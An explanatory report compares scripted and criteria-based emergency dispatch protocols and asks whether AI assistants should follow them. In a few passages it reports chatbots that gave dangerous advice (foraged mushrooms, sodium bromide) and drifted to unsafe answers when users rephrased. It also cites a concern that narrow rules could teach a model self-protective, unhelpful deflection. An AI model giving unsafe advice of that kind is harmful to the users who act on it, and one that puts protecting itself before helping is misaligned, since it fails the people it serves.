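# Should AI assistants answering emergency queries follow structured dispatch protocols?

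## How dispatchers and poison centres handle an emergency call

Emergency medical dispatch means answering a call for medical help, deciding what to send, and telling the caller what to do until it arrives. The call-taker usually follows a dispatch protocol, a written procedure for questioning the caller, setting a priority and giving instructions. The first formal protocols date from the late 1970s. People now ask AI assistants (general chatbots built on large language models and open to the public) the same urgent questions, and the assistants usually answer without a protocol. Whether they should have one depends a good deal on what a protocol does for a call-taker.

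Suppose a frightened user types to an assistant: "My dad just collapsed and he's sort of breathing, what do I do?" A 911 call-taker who heard this would ask for the address and then whether the father is awake. If he isn't, "sort of breathing" is enough for the call-taker to act on, at least under the guidelines for 911 centres in King County, the area around Seattle. *Criteria Based Dispatch* (King County Emergency Medical Services Division, 2004) instructs call-takers to treat the patient as not breathing normally when the caller has looked at the chest and is still unsure, or describes the breathing as anything other than normal. The call-taker then sends paramedics and offers to talk the caller through CPR (cardiopulmonary resuscitation).

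The rule is this blunt because of agonal breathing, the gasping that can follow cardiac arrest. The heart no longer pumps blood effectively, but the brainstem keeps signalling the breathing muscles, sometimes for several minutes, and the chest heaves without taking in enough air. A relative can mistake this for normal breathing. The guidelines list words that should alert a call-taker, including snoring, snorting, gurgling, "barely breathing" and "takes breath now and then". If a caller says his father is snoring on the kitchen floor and won't wake up, the father may well be in cardiac arrest.

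Other American guidance is similar. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *PSAP Script* (a PSAP, or public safety answering point, is a 911 centre) tells call-takers who can't get a clear answer to ask what the breathing sounds like and how often the breaths come, and to send an ambulance if they hear any of a similar list of words. The American Heart Association's 2025 guidelines, which the emergency physician William Fales summarises in *EMS Dispatch*, tell call-takers to assume cardiac arrest whenever an unresponsive patient's breathing is abnormal, agonal or absent.

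### Two kinds of protocol

Dispatch protocols come in two main designs. A scripted protocol gives the call-taker questions to read word for word in a set order. The best known is the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), which the physician Jeff Clawson began in Utah. Most of the United States now uses it. Call-takers once worked through it on cards and now mostly use software.

Criteria-based dispatch lists the signs that justify each level of response and leaves the questioning to a trained call-taker. According to King County's *Emergency Medical Dispatch (EMD) Program*, the county reviewed the protocols then available, decided to write its own, developed this system in 1989 and began using it in 1990. Norway adapted the King County guidelines, and Denmark and Sweden then based theirs on Norway's, according to Naganathan and Moy's *Dispatch Protocols and Cardiac Arrest*.

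### The call, step by step

Call-takers ask for the location first or nearly first. The opening questions in MPDS are called Case Entry, and Warren County, Ohio's *Medical Priority Dispatch System*, an orientation for ambulance crews, lists them in order. The call-taker asks for the address and phone number, then what happened, the patient's age, and whether the patient is awake and breathing. In King County the call-taker asks what the caller is reporting and then asks for the address. These opening questions are the only mandatory ones in the King County system. Getting the address early lets a colleague send a crew while the questions continue, which is why the 2025 Heart Association guidelines put location ahead of any attempt to identify a cardiac arrest. Mobile networks do transmit the caller's position, but the federal standard for 2021 that Fales cites was accuracy within 50 metres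 on 80% of calls. In a block of flats, an area that size could include a hundred homes.

Next the call-taker works out the main complaint, which is harder than it sounds because callers offer a diagnosis, such as "heart attack" or "panic attack", instead of describing what they see, such as a man clutching his chest. According to the Journal of Emergency Dispatch, the magazine of the academy that maintains MPDS, the third Case Entry question, "Okay, tell me exactly what happened", is meant to draw out a description that the call-taker can interpret. The call-taker then picks one of about three dozen complaint protocols, based on how the injury happened or, for an illness, on the main symptom. King County's guidelines have 24 such categories, from abdominal pain to motor vehicle accidents.

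The two designs differ most in how they handle the key questions, which are specific to the complaint. MPDS call-takers read them out. Two recur across most of the protocols, whether the patient is completely alert and whether the patient is breathing normally. Fraizer explains in *Completely Alert?* that these refine what Case Entry has already covered, so a call-taker who has established that the patient is breathing then asks about the quality of that breathing. King County's call-takers ask about normal breathing at the outset. This difference has caused some friction. A two-question rule (not awake, not breathing normally, go) has spread under the nickname "No-No-Go", and the MPDS academy refuses to endorse it. In a 2021 statement that Fales quotes, the academy said the rule might do as a bare minimum for a centre with no structured protocol, but declined to support adding it to MPDS.

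King County's complaint cards list suggested questions under the heading "Vital Points", but call-takers don't have to ask them. If the caller volunteers a qualifying sign, the call-taker dispatches immediately. For example, if a woman opens with "my husband is 52 and he has chest pain", the call-taker can send paramedics without asking anything more, because the chest pain card calls for them for any man of 40 or over. Norway's version is more structured. *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval* (Ellensen, Wisborg and colleagues, 2016) describes how the Norwegian call-taker begins on a start page with location and consciousness, then chooses one of 36 cards. Each card lists criteria from most to least urgent. The call-taker starts at the top, rephrases each criterion as a question, and stops at the first one the patient meets.

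The answers lead to a priority code. *Determinant Codes Versus Response* (Clawson and Dernocoeur, 2001) explains the MPDS code 12-D-2. The 12 is the protocol for seizures, D is the Delta level, and 2 is the line "continuous or multiple seizures". According to Clawson and Dernocoeur, the six levels (Echo, Delta, Charlie, Bravo, Alpha and Omega) reflect how many responders should go, with what skills and how fast. They reject reading the levels as a scale of severity, although Warren County's short glosses suggest one (Echo for extreme conditions of breathing, Alpha for non-urgent care). Each local service decides with its medical director which vehicles to send for each code. The call-taker may send more than the code calls for, but may send less only if the patient's symptoms or situation have improved.

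A King County code looks similar but is simpler. M means paramedics and a basic crew with lights and sirens, R a basic crew with lights and sirens, Y a basic crew driving normally, and T a transfer to a nurse line with no vehicle sent. The call-taker checks for M criteria first, and any one is enough to send paramedics. On the chest pain card, a man of 40 qualifies for paramedics on age alone, while a man of 39 with no other worrying sign gets a basic crew. So criteria-based dispatch also has hard rules, but they govern what the centre sends and mostly leave the call-taker to decide how to get the information.

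All of this is triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care and what kind. Over-triage is rating a case as more urgent than it is, as when paramedics race to a 45-year-old with chest pain and find acid reflux. Under-triage is rating it as less urgent than it is, as when a call-taker mistakes a heart attack for indigestion and sends no paramedics. King County counts both errors, which it calls "oversend" and "undersend", by comparing the code on each call with what happened to the patient. Ellensen and colleagues note that dispatch services generally accept some over-triage because it is hard to judge a patient by telephone and under-triage can put the patient at risk.

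Once help is on its way, the call-taker gives the caller pre-arrival instructions, which are mostly simple steps to take until it arrives. For abdominal pain, a King County call-taker tells the caller to give the patient nothing by mouth, allow whatever position is comfortable and gather any medicines. For cardiac arrest, choking and childbirth, call-takers in both systems use a separate set of written instructions, which leave those using criteria-based dispatch much less freedom than usual.

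In telephone CPR, a bystander gives chest compressions on a call-taker's instructions. With the collapsed father, the King County call-taker asks whether there is a defibrillator nearby and, if there isn't, "Would you like to do CPR until help arrives?" If the son agrees, the call-taker takes him through the instructions for an adult. The 2025 American Heart Association guidelines recommend compressions only for adults, so he doesn't need to attempt mouth-to-mouth. *Telecommunicator Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, an earlier policy statement from the association, describes the call-taker and the caller as a team, which is about right because the call-taker knows what to do and the caller is there to do it.

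MPDS also standardises how a call ends. The call-taker can close a routine call with set wording, disconnect urgently when other work demands it, or stay on the line until the crew arrives. King County's call-takers tell the caller to stay on the line and avoid putting anyone on hold. If the son refuses to try CPR, the call-taker reassures him that help has been notified and stays on the line with him if possible. An AI assistant can keep a conversation open for as long as the user likes, but it ordinarily can't send an ambulance.

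### Who answers, and how anyone checks

Clawson designed MPDS for dispatchers who hold the academy's training and certificate; they need not be nurses or paramedics. The Norwegian guideline assumes medical knowledge, and registered nurses answer the calls. There are exceptions to this pairing of scripts with lay staff and criteria with clinicians. King County's call-takers are 911-centre staff who have taken the county's course. Naganathan and Moy report that Denmark used nurses and paramedics, while Sweden, on a closely related guideline, also employed people with no formal medical background. In the United States, about 54% of the roughly 4,600 primary 911 centres provide medical dispatch themselves, by the figures Fales gives, and others pass the caller to a second centre.

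*The Evolution Of Dispatch* (Barrus and Murray, 2025), the academy's own history, quotes the software developer Richard Saalsaa on why the makers of MPDS prefer a script. He complains that rival guidelines left things up to an operator who was "rarely highly skilled enough" for the freedom. This is a vendor's view of its competitors, and which design makes call-takers more accurate has to be tested.

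Compliance, meaning how closely a call-taker follows the protocol, is easier to audit with a script. With MPDS, a reviewer can go through a case and mark each question. Clawson did this with a paper checkbox form, which Saalsaa later turned into software. A call-taker who says "he's breathing okay, though?" instead of the scripted question has departed from the protocol, even if the answer is right. Criteria-based dispatch has no fixed wording to compare against, and critics have long complained that supervisors can't tell whether staff are using the guideline. To measure compliance in Norway, Ellensen and colleagues listened to recordings and counted how many criteria above the chosen one the call had left unaddressed. If a nurse chooses the fifth line of a card and two of the four lines above it never came up, the count is two.

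### Before protocols

In the late 1960s Clawson was an ambulance technician in Salt Lake City. According to EMS1, a trade news site, emergency calls came in on the ambulance station's ordinary seven-digit number. He would answer, forward the phone to the company owners' home, and drive to the patient. Barrus and Murray call the method of those years "just-answer-the-phone" dispatch. In 1978, when he was medical consultant to the city's fire department, he wrote 29 protocols with key questions, pre-arrival instructions and response codes, according to the Journal of Emergency Dispatch's *BABY STEPS*, though Naganathan and Moy date the system to 1977. Utah began certifying medical dispatchers in 1983.

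Many places continued to handle emergency calls without a structured protocol. On the morning of 27 May 1984, Les Hiles rang the fire department in Racine, Wisconsin, and asked for the rescue squad for his friend Rena DeLacy, who was 43. He said she was hyperventilating and could hardly breathe. The U.S. District Court, E.D. Wisconsin, set out the recordings in *Archie v. City of Racine* (1986). The dispatcher, George Giese, asked to speak to DeLacy, heard her struggling to breathe, told her to breathe into a paper bag, and sent nobody. Nearly eight hours later Hiles rang again to say that the bag hadn't worked, and Giese repeated the advice. Hiles found her dead early the next morning. She had died of respiratory failure from emphysema and pneumonia. The U.S. Court of Appeals, Seventh Circuit, noted in *Archie v. City of Racine* (1988) that a physician had testified that oxygen and proper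 care could have saved her.

Giese's paper-bag remedy for hyperventilation appeared in a first-aid book. His mistake was to accept the caller's diagnosis and treat that. He also admitted thinking Hiles a nuisance, and it was the only time in four years that he had declined to send help, so the case is weak evidence of how often unscripted dispatch went wrong. The department's policy was to answer all emergency calls, but it had no written definition of an emergency and no written policy on a dispatcher's discretion. By contrast, under King County's later card for breathing difficulty, rapid, laboured breathing is enough by itself for dispatchers to send paramedics. Even a patient with a known history of hyperventilation gets a basic crew, and the only complaint on the card that brings no vehicle is a stuffy nose or cold symptoms. The court dismissed the family's claim because it found no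 constitutional right to rescue services, but it held that DeLacy should unquestionably have had them.

Cities adopted protocols partly out of fear of such cases. The Los Angeles Fire Department adopted Clawson's system in 1988 after critics called some of its medical responses "seriously mishandled", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fire Dept. Begins Overhaul of Medical Emergency System*. Warren County's orientation lists consistency as a benefit and adds that fewer errors mean less liability. Cities also wanted to conserve paramedics, because a service that sends them to every sprained ankle may have none free for the next cardiac arrest. King County therefore based its criteria on what level of care each patient needs and whether a few minutes' delay would make any difference.

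### Poison centres

A poison centre is a telephone service that advises the public, ambulance crews and hospitals about harmful or possibly harmful substances. In the United States, a single toll-free number connects callers to their local centre. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Forging a Poison Prevention and Control System* (2004), most of the specialists who answer are nurses and pharmacists whom the centre has trained in poisoning. They can phone a physician toxicologist at any hour, and outside experts are on call for subjects such as mushrooms and snakes. The specialist takes down the details of the patient and the product, looks the product up in a database of ingredients, toxicity and treatments, and judges how serious the exposure is. Often the specialist advises staying at home, and otherwise refers the caller to a hospital and gives the staff there the details of the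 case. Where needed, the specialist calls back to find out whether symptoms have appeared and whether the caller followed the advice. A toddler who seems well ten minutes after swallowing tablets may be ill four hours later, and there is no professional in the house to check. A 911 call-taker has less reason to call back once an ambulance crew has taken over.

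## Three views of what an AI assistant should do

Three views of what an AI assistant is for lead to different answers to the son whose father is "sort of breathing". The fixed-protocol view is that the assistant should follow set steps, as a call-taker does. It would tell him to ring 911, ask whether his father is awake and breathing normally, and have him start chest compressions if the answers call for them. The judgement view is that the assistant should reason from what he has written, ask for whatever is missing and fit its advice to the case. The hand-over view is that it should tell him to ring 911 and leave the rest to the call-taker.

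Under all three views, the assistant should tell him to call 911, and they differ only over what else it should do. They differ more when the danger is unclear. Suppose a mother writes that her two-year-old may have eaten some of her iron tablets. An assistant following a protocol would ask her a fixed set of questions about the child and the tablets. One using its judgement might ask how many tablets are missing and decide what to do next based on her answer. One that hands over would only give her the number of a poison centre.

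### The case for a fixed protocol

The National Association of EMS (emergency medical services) Physicians, a group of doctors who oversee ambulance services, holds that human medical dispatchers should have to use a formal protocol that physicians have approved. It also wants pre-arrival instructions to be mandatory in any centre that questions callers and prioritises medical calls. The instructions should suit a call-taker who can't see the patient and a caller with no training. A physician would be responsible for the medical side of each centre, and supervisors would check compliance.

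A call-taker with a screaming caller at the end of a night shift may forget to ask about breathing, but is less likely to forget if a protocol puts the question on the screen. Two call-takers with the same protocol should send the same help to the same patient. If a patient dies, a reviewer can compare the call with the protocol, but reviewers in Racine had no protocol to compare the paper-bag advice with.

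The association's position is about dispatchers, and its reasons apply to AI assistants to differing degrees. An assistant doesn't tire or panic, so the argument from stress applies mainly to the user, who may leave out a crucial fact unless asked. The arguments about forgotten questions and checkable records apply to the assistant itself.

In *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue for using flowcharts to guide medical chatbots. They say that chatbots often give vague advice and sometimes invent facts, and that clinicians can't easily check a chatbot's output before the public starts using it. They therefore built a system around 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association's family medical guide. The user gives an age, a sex and a main complaint, and one language model picks the chart that fits. A second model reads each reply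 and decides whether it answers the chart's current yes-or-no question. A third rephrases the next question in friendly words.

For abdominal pain, the first question in the chart is whether the user has had similar pain that comes and goes. "No, this is the first time" is a clear no, so the system moves on. If the reply is "maybe", the system asks again. Each path ends in a recommendation, such as self-care at home, seeing a doctor or going to an emergency department. If no chart fits, the system tells the user to seek medical care.

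This approach is attractive because users can write freely while the medical content comes from the charts. Clinicians can read the exact path a conversation took and edit a chart they disagree with. The system also handled about 99% of simulated replies acceptably.

But waiting for a clear answer suits a stomach ache better than a cardiac arrest. If a system following a chart asked whether the father was breathing normally and the user replied "sort of", it would stay on that question, whereas King County's call-takers treat an unclear answer as a no and go on to CPR. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a separate path for uncertain answers, which an emergency chart would certainly need. Unlike a purpose-built triage tool, a general assistant also has to detect that a conversation about something else, such as dinner, has become an emergency before it can start a protocol.

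### The case for judgement

In dispatch, the judgement view most closely resembles the criteria-based tradition of King County and Norway. Its defenders hold that a trained person who knows which signs matter can find them without a script. Applying this argument to AI requires showing that an assistant has comparable knowledge and uses it.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue for something similar in AI. They object to tests that make a model choose one of four letters and forbid it to ask questions, because, they write, "Triage is a conversation". They gave six models 60 vignettes (short written cases with an agreed right answer), reworded as a patient might put them, and let the models reply in prose. By their keyword count, 60% of the 720 replies gave advice that depended on missing information,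 and 37% asked the patient at least one direct question.

One vignette describes the symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood when the body lacks insulin, but gives no test results. The models typically replied that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check glucose and ketones immediately, get medical attention that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The official answer was to go to the emergency department immediately. A physician who reviewed two sampled replies, from this case and a similar one about asthma, considered the same-day advice appropriate and safe.

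Conditional advice of this kind is useful because the user can act on it even if the conversation stops there. It also requires the user to own a meter, read it correctly and act on the reading. In these tests the exchange ended after one reply, so nobody knows how well the plans would have worked. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call a test with scripted follow-up answers the most important experiment still missing. Very little of the advice for the collapsed father can be conditional, because his son needs to be pushing on his chest.

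Anthropic makes a broader argument for judgement in *Claude's Constitution*, its published account of how it wants its AI assistant, Claude, to behave. In it, Askell and Carlsmith prefer good judgement to strict rules in most situations. They point out that we trust experienced senior professionals to depart from checklists, and they think Claude is capable enough to be trusted similarly.

Their other reason is that a model trained on a narrow rule may draw a wider lesson from it. In their example, Claude is trained to always recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't help the user. Claude might come to treat protecting itself as more important than helping the person, and then behave that way elsewhere. This worry has no real equivalent in dispatch, because a supervisor can make staff follow a chest pain card with little risk of changing their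 characters.

Askell and Carlsmith also say rules are better when errors are so severe that predictability matters most, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. A cardiac arrest surely meets the first condition, and it may meet the second, depending on how well models judge urgency. So someone could accept their argument and still want fixed steps for a collapsed patient.

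Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects to comparing Claude with senior professionals. It argues that professionals earn their discretion by being accountable, and that Claude has "no license to revoke" and no liability for a bad call. This lack of accountability would be a problem even if Claude were as accurate as a nurse. A protocol doesn't automatically solve it, because a record of every question creates accountability only if someone reads it.

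### Meehl and the broken leg

Psychologists have argued over rules and expert judgement since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl compared experts who weighed up information about a person with fixed formulas that combined it. He found about twenty studies, on questions such as who would do well in training and who would reoffend on parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. One likely reason is that a formula always gives the same fact the same weight, while an expert's weighting may change from day to day.

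Meehl also described an exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then you learn that he has just broken his leg. You would drop the formula, because the broken leg will keep him home and is too rare for anyone to have included it in the formula. But Meehl warned that experts who look for such exceptions find too many, and lose accuracy by overriding the formula each time.

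If this holds for emergencies, a fixed rule should do better than case-by-case reasoning wherever the same decision keeps coming up, as with an unresponsive patient whose breathing is odd. The Racine dispatcher's mistake looks like a false exception. He had no formula to override, but he treated the word "hyperventilating" as a special fact that made a woman's struggle for breath harmless. Some exceptions are real. If the user is on a boat with a data connection and no way to phone, an assistant ought to notice that "ring 911" is useless advice. A protocol can include a line for boats, but its author can't foresee every exception.

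Meehl's comparison applies only partly to emergency calls, however, because he was mainly concerned with how to combine information once somebody has it, and much of a call-taker's work is getting it. His findings therefore support a firm rule for acting on the answers much more strongly than they support reading the questions word for word. King County's system, which sets strict criteria for what to send but gives call-takers freedom in how they question callers, fits his findings about as well as MPDS does. His formulas also came from records of what had happened to people, while a physician can write a protocol from medical opinion. If that opinion is wrong, everyone who follows the protocol will make the same mistake.

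It isn't obvious whether an AI assistant belongs with the experts or the formulas in Meehl's comparison. It runs on a computer, but it isn't a formula in his sense, because it can give different advice when the same question is worded differently. To the extent that this happens in emergencies, an assistant is inconsistent in the way experts are, and a protocol might help it for the same reason that formulas outperform experts.

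### The case for handing over

Craig Smollin, a medical director at the California Poison Control System, doubts that chatbots should assess possible poisonings at all. In Oakdale Leader's *Risk concerns when asking AI health questions*, he grants that an assistant can explain what a substance is but says it "can't safely evaluate an exposure", because the risk depends on age, weight, dose, timing and the exact product. He also says chatbots often give good advice at first, then unsafe advice as users rephrase the question. The article recommends calling the poison centre first if a question starts with "I accidentally took" or "My child ate".

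An assistant could ask for all five facts on Smollin's list, so his argument holds only if assistants don't ask or if they misjudge the answers. Drummond makes the first claim in *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control*, an article for the Virginia hospital system UVA Health. She writes that chatbots don't reliably check whether the patient is a child or an adult, and points out that the iron supplement she takes safely could harm her three-year-old. Chris Holstege, who directs UVA Health's poison centre, tells her that AI can give inaccurate and sometimes dangerous information, depending on its sources.

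Drummond also describes a man in Japan who fell ill after an AI told him his foraged mushrooms were edible, and a man in Washington State who got bromide poisoning after replacing his table salt with sodium bromide on ChatGPT's advice. These cases are good reasons to distrust a chatbot on what is safe to swallow, but they are weaker support for handing over emergencies, because in both the bad advice came before the emergency began.

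A better argument for handing over to a human service is that it can act on the answers, by sending a crew or ringing back later. The complaint about missing questions weakens as assistants get better at asking them, but even an assistant that asked perfect questions would have no ambulance to send.

In July 2026, the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) and other emergency-medicine organisations endorsed a related position on AI in their own work. ACEP's *Statement of Principles* says that physicians must keep authority over decisions about patient care and that AI must enhance clinical judgement without replacing it. It also calls for physicians to lead the governance of these tools, and for independent validation and monitoring in real use.

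None of the ten principles mentions a chatbot used at home, so the hand-over view has to extend them. If a physician should keep the decision when an emergency department uses AI, it seems odd to leave it to AI when no physician is present. But the son in the kitchen may have nobody else to ask until a call-taker answers. A supporter of fixed protocols could also cite the same statement, since physicians would control what the assistant tells the son if they wrote, approved and monitored the protocol.

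Handing over also requires judgement, or a rule, about when to do it. The poison centre's opening phrases are a very short protocol, but they would miss a parent who writes only that the baby is sleepy and there is an open bottle on the floor.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

Anthropic's constitution says that when a life is at risk, Claude should by default refer users to emergency services or provide basic safety information, even if it can't go into more detail. This applies whatever the instructions from operators, the companies that build products on Claude and can restrict what it talks about. For example, if a furniture shop limits Claude to questions about sofas and a customer types that her mother has collapsed, Claude should still tell her to ring for an ambulance or give her basic safety information.

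Because of the "or", Claude could satisfy the rule by giving only a phone number or only first aid. The rule doesn't specify questions about breathing or an order of steps. Anthropic's position is therefore nearest to the judgement view, with a minimum that comes mostly from the hand-over view.

Anthropic has gone further towards a fixed step for suicide and self-harm. Its *Protecting well being of users* describes a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations on Claude's website for signs of risk. When the classifier finds them, a banner directs the user to a trained professional, a helpline or resources for their country, regardless of what Claude writes.

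OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out its rules in the *Model Spec* (2025), which includes a commitment that people should have "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information" from its models. This covers the company's own consumer products. OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow the same principle but doesn't require them to, so its commitment is looser than Anthropic's rule for operators. OpenAI's commitment is also about information, and leaves open whether the assistant should question the user or send them elsewhere.

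OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes five underlying values, and OpenAI wants models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found that the top-level principles, including the one on safety-critical information, had not changed. He considers the document a set of rules for action and contrasts it with Anthropic's emphasis on character.

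These rules don't put OpenAI closer to the fixed-protocol view, because much of the 2025 version covers whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a developer and a user want different things, whereas a call-taker's protocol sets out what to ask a frightened person next. In a medical emergency, the published principle leaves the assistant to work out what to ask, which is closer to the judgement view. On self-harm, OpenAI is closer to the handing-over view. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes how ChatGPT shows local crisis resources, encourages users to contact professionals or people they trust, and in the most serious cases directs them to emergency help.

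Neither company's public text is complete. Askell and Carlsmith mention more specific guidelines, including some on medical advice, and Anthropic may use some of these in training without publishing them widely. OpenAI warns that the public Model Spec may omit details. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

### Where the views part on the facts

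Some of the disagreement is about who should be responsible for a decision that could kill someone, which no experiment will settle, but much of the rest is about facts.

The fixed-protocol view depends on call-takers making better decisions when they ask set questions and follow the script closely. If trained staff do just as well with a list of criteria, a script's only advantage is that it is easier to check. It also matters how often a rigid script's wording confuses callers or its questions take too long. A script that catches one more cardiac arrest but delays compressions in ten others may do more harm than good.

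The main issue for the judgement view is whether assistants recognise emergencies without a protocol and ask for the facts they lack. Smollin's objection is much weaker if an assistant reliably asks for the child's weight and the name of the product, and then uses the answers properly. Supporters of protocols also need to show that AI assistants can follow them, because a written protocol is of little use if the assistant skips steps or misreads the replies.

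The hand-over view depends on what users do after an assistant tells them to call 911. If nearly all of them call and get through quickly, handing over does little harm, but the assistant's own instructions matter much more if many hesitate, can't phone, or wait minutes for an answer.

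## Do scripts, and keeping to them, make call-takers more accurate?

Call-takers probably recognise more emergencies with a protocol than without one, and still more when they use it consistently. Nobody has shown that a script read word for word works better than a list of criteria. The evidence on all of this is thin. *The accuracy of medical dispatch* (Bohm and Kurland, 2018) reviewed 18 studies published between 2012 and 2017 and rated the evidence as very low to low overall. It counted only one prospective study, meaning one planned before the calls came in.

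*Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) is a larger review for the international committee that assesses the evidence behind resuscitation guidelines. The reviewers found 26 studies of dispatch protocols but no randomised trial comparing one type with another. Most studies compared a city before and after a change, or two cities with each other, and something besides the protocol nearly always differed.

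Most of this research is about cardiac arrest, partly because the ambulance crew can check the call-taker's answer when they arrive. The usual measure is the share of confirmed arrests that call-takers recognised, so a call-taker who treated every call as a cardiac arrest would score 100%. Twenty of the 26 studies gave only that figure and left out false alarms.

### Adopting a protocol

London's call-takers worked without a structured protocol until the ambulance service adopted a version of MPDS, the scripted system. Before the change and for three years after it, the service counted the patients whom call-takers coded as being in cardiac arrest and whom crews then found in arrest. Naganathan and Moy report that this number tripled (a 200% rise). At least some of the rise is probably real, but the count doesn't show what share of all arrests call-takers identified. Call-takers working without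 a protocol may also have sent an ambulance at full speed to a "collapse" without recording a cardiac arrest.

The service also tracked compliance over 32 months. When compliance was higher, a larger share of the calls coded as cardiac arrest were cardiac arrests. The correlation was fairly strong, with compliance statistically accounting for 65% of the variation (r² = 0.65). However, this outcome reflects only false alarms, so a service could improve on it while missing just as many arrests as before. Compliance and accuracy could also have risen together because staff were getting used to a new system.

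Other places gained less. In Taiwan, recognition rose from 55% to 69% after call-takers without a protocol began using a criteria-based one, but they also received extensive training and quality checks. Belgian call-takers recognised no more arrests after their centres introduced a protocol, and a Czech comparison found no difference between having one and not. A protocol can evidently help, but these results make it hard to say how much of London's improvement came from the questions and how much from the other changes introduced with them.

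### Scripts against criteria

The best-known comparison of the two designs is between Oslo, where nurses use the Norwegian criteria, and Richmond, Virginia, which uses MPDS. Call-takers in the two cities recognised cardiac arrests about equally often. When they missed one, they had usually mistaken agonal breathing for normal breathing. Richmond sent ambulances faster. In both cities, about four minutes passed before anyone started chest compressions.

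The call-takers in both cities were doing much the same thing, so this result is not a clear test of a script against judgement. Ellensen and colleagues note that call-takers established whether the patient was conscious in 100% of the Richmond calls and 97% of the Oslo calls, and detected that breathing had stopped in 100% and 98%. Oslo's nurses got these two crucial facts almost every time without set wording to read out. So trained nurses can do without the script, at least for cardiac arrest, but the comparison doesn't show what happens when call-takers tend to forget the questions.

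The 2025 American Heart Association guidelines fit this result reasonably well. Their rule on abnormal breathing specifies how to interpret the caller's answers, and a call-taker can apply it with either kind of protocol.

Centres with closely related criteria can differ far more than Oslo and Richmond did. Among arrests from 2016 onwards in which nobody had started CPR before the call, call-takers recognised 71% in Copenhagen, 83% in Stockholm and 96% in Oslo, according to *Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia*. They addressed abnormal breathing in 34%, 7% and 98% of calls, in the same order. Oslo's lead supports the idea that asking about breathing matters. Stockholm's result is harder to explain, because its call-takers rarely addressed breathing yet recognised more arrests than Copenhagen's.

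A script doesn't guarantee accuracy either. NHS Pathways is one of the two structured systems that English ambulance services use. It initially missed 753 of 3,119 cardiac arrests (24%), according to *Ambulance telephone triage using 'NHS Pathways' to identify adult cardiac arrest*. Only about 27% of the calls it classified as cardiac arrest were real arrests. The 3,119 arrests were spread among 469,400 emergency calls, or about one call in 150.

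Changing what a protocol tells call-takers to do about breathing has produced clearer gains. In one American study, a new protocol had callers who said the patient was breathing, or weren't sure, count the breaths aloud and hold the phone near the patient's mouth. Recognition of cardiac arrest rose from 72% to 81%. Another American team calculated that call-takers who asked only about consciousness would have recognised every arrest, compared with 90% when they also asked about breathing, but would have sent a cardiac arrest response to three times as many people who weren't in arrest. Wording also matters, as Los Angeles found when it replaced MPDS with its own protocol, but that was a change from one set of questions to another.

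An Israeli experiment tested the two designs more directly. In *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Protocol Comparison* (Perry, Wacht and colleagues, 2019), participants took a simulated call from a bystander and decided whether the patient was in cardiac arrest. Ambulance technicians training to be paramedics used a criteria-based protocol, and people with no healthcare background used a scripted one. The technicians were right 86% of the time and the others 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.60). The scripted group was faster, taking 33 seconds compared with the technicians' 50.

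The two groups differed in both protocol and background, so it is unclear which caused the difference in speed. The result is still useful, because this is roughly how services use the two designs. People with no clinical training and a good script did about as well as people with some clinical training and a list. If that holds up, the main benefit of a script is that it lets a service hire people who aren't clinicians, which is largely what its makers designed it for.

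### The same staff with two protocols

Torlén, Kurland and colleagues (2017), in *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy*, had the same people use both protocols to avoid comparing different staff. Fifty-three call-takers from Sweden's emergency number volunteered, eight of them nurses. Each took 26 calls, 13 with each protocol, and the researchers randomised which protocol came first. The callers were actors playing patients or relatives, using details that the researchers had drawn from real recordings. The calls covered the six most common complaints, including chest pain, stroke and vague problems that fit no category. Eight experts had agreed beforehand on the right priority for each call.

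One protocol was the Medical Index, a criteria-based guideline with three levels of urgency that most of Sweden already used. The other was a prototype called RETTS-A, which has four levels and leaves less to the call-taker's judgment. In RETTS-A, the call-taker must first grade the patient's breathing and mental state, then choose one or two symptom flowcharts. Each of these produces a colour, and the most urgent colour becomes the priority. Neither protocol is a script to read aloud, so the test compared two ways of setting a priority.

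The analysis covered 1,293 calls, of which 1,278 had a priority that the researchers could score.

| | Medical Index | RETTS-A |
|---|---|---|
| Correct priority | 55% | 48% |
| Under-triage | 6.3% | 23.4% |
| Over-triage | 37.9% | 28.6% |
| Most urgent calls given the top level | 82.6% | 54.0% |
| Correct priority if RETTS-A's top two levels count as one | 55% | 66% |

The Medical Index did better than RETTS-A on the main measure, but the comparison favored it. The call-takers had trained on the Medical Index and had a median of seven years' experience at the emergency service. None had worked with RETTS-A, for which they received reading material two weeks before the test and a 30-minute briefing on the day. New call-takers in Sweden were getting six months of training at the time, so the result is weak evidence of how well people could use RETTS-A once they knew it.

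The number of levels also affects accuracy, because a call-taker with four options has more ways to be wrong than one with three. When Torlén and colleagues merged the top two RETTS-A levels, its accuracy rose to 66% and the ranking of the protocols reversed. Which protocol was more accurate therefore depends on whether confusing red with orange counts as a mistake. It probably should to some extent, since red was for the patients who most urgently needed help.

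The choice of levels can explain at most part of the gap in under-triage. The published percentages imply that the experts put 100 of the RETTS-A calls in the top level and that call-takers missed 46 of them. Even if all 46 were placed just one level down, so that merging the two levels would remove those errors, about 105 of the 644 calls (16%) would still be under-triaged, compared with 6% for the Medical Index. Unfamiliarity could account for the remaining difference.

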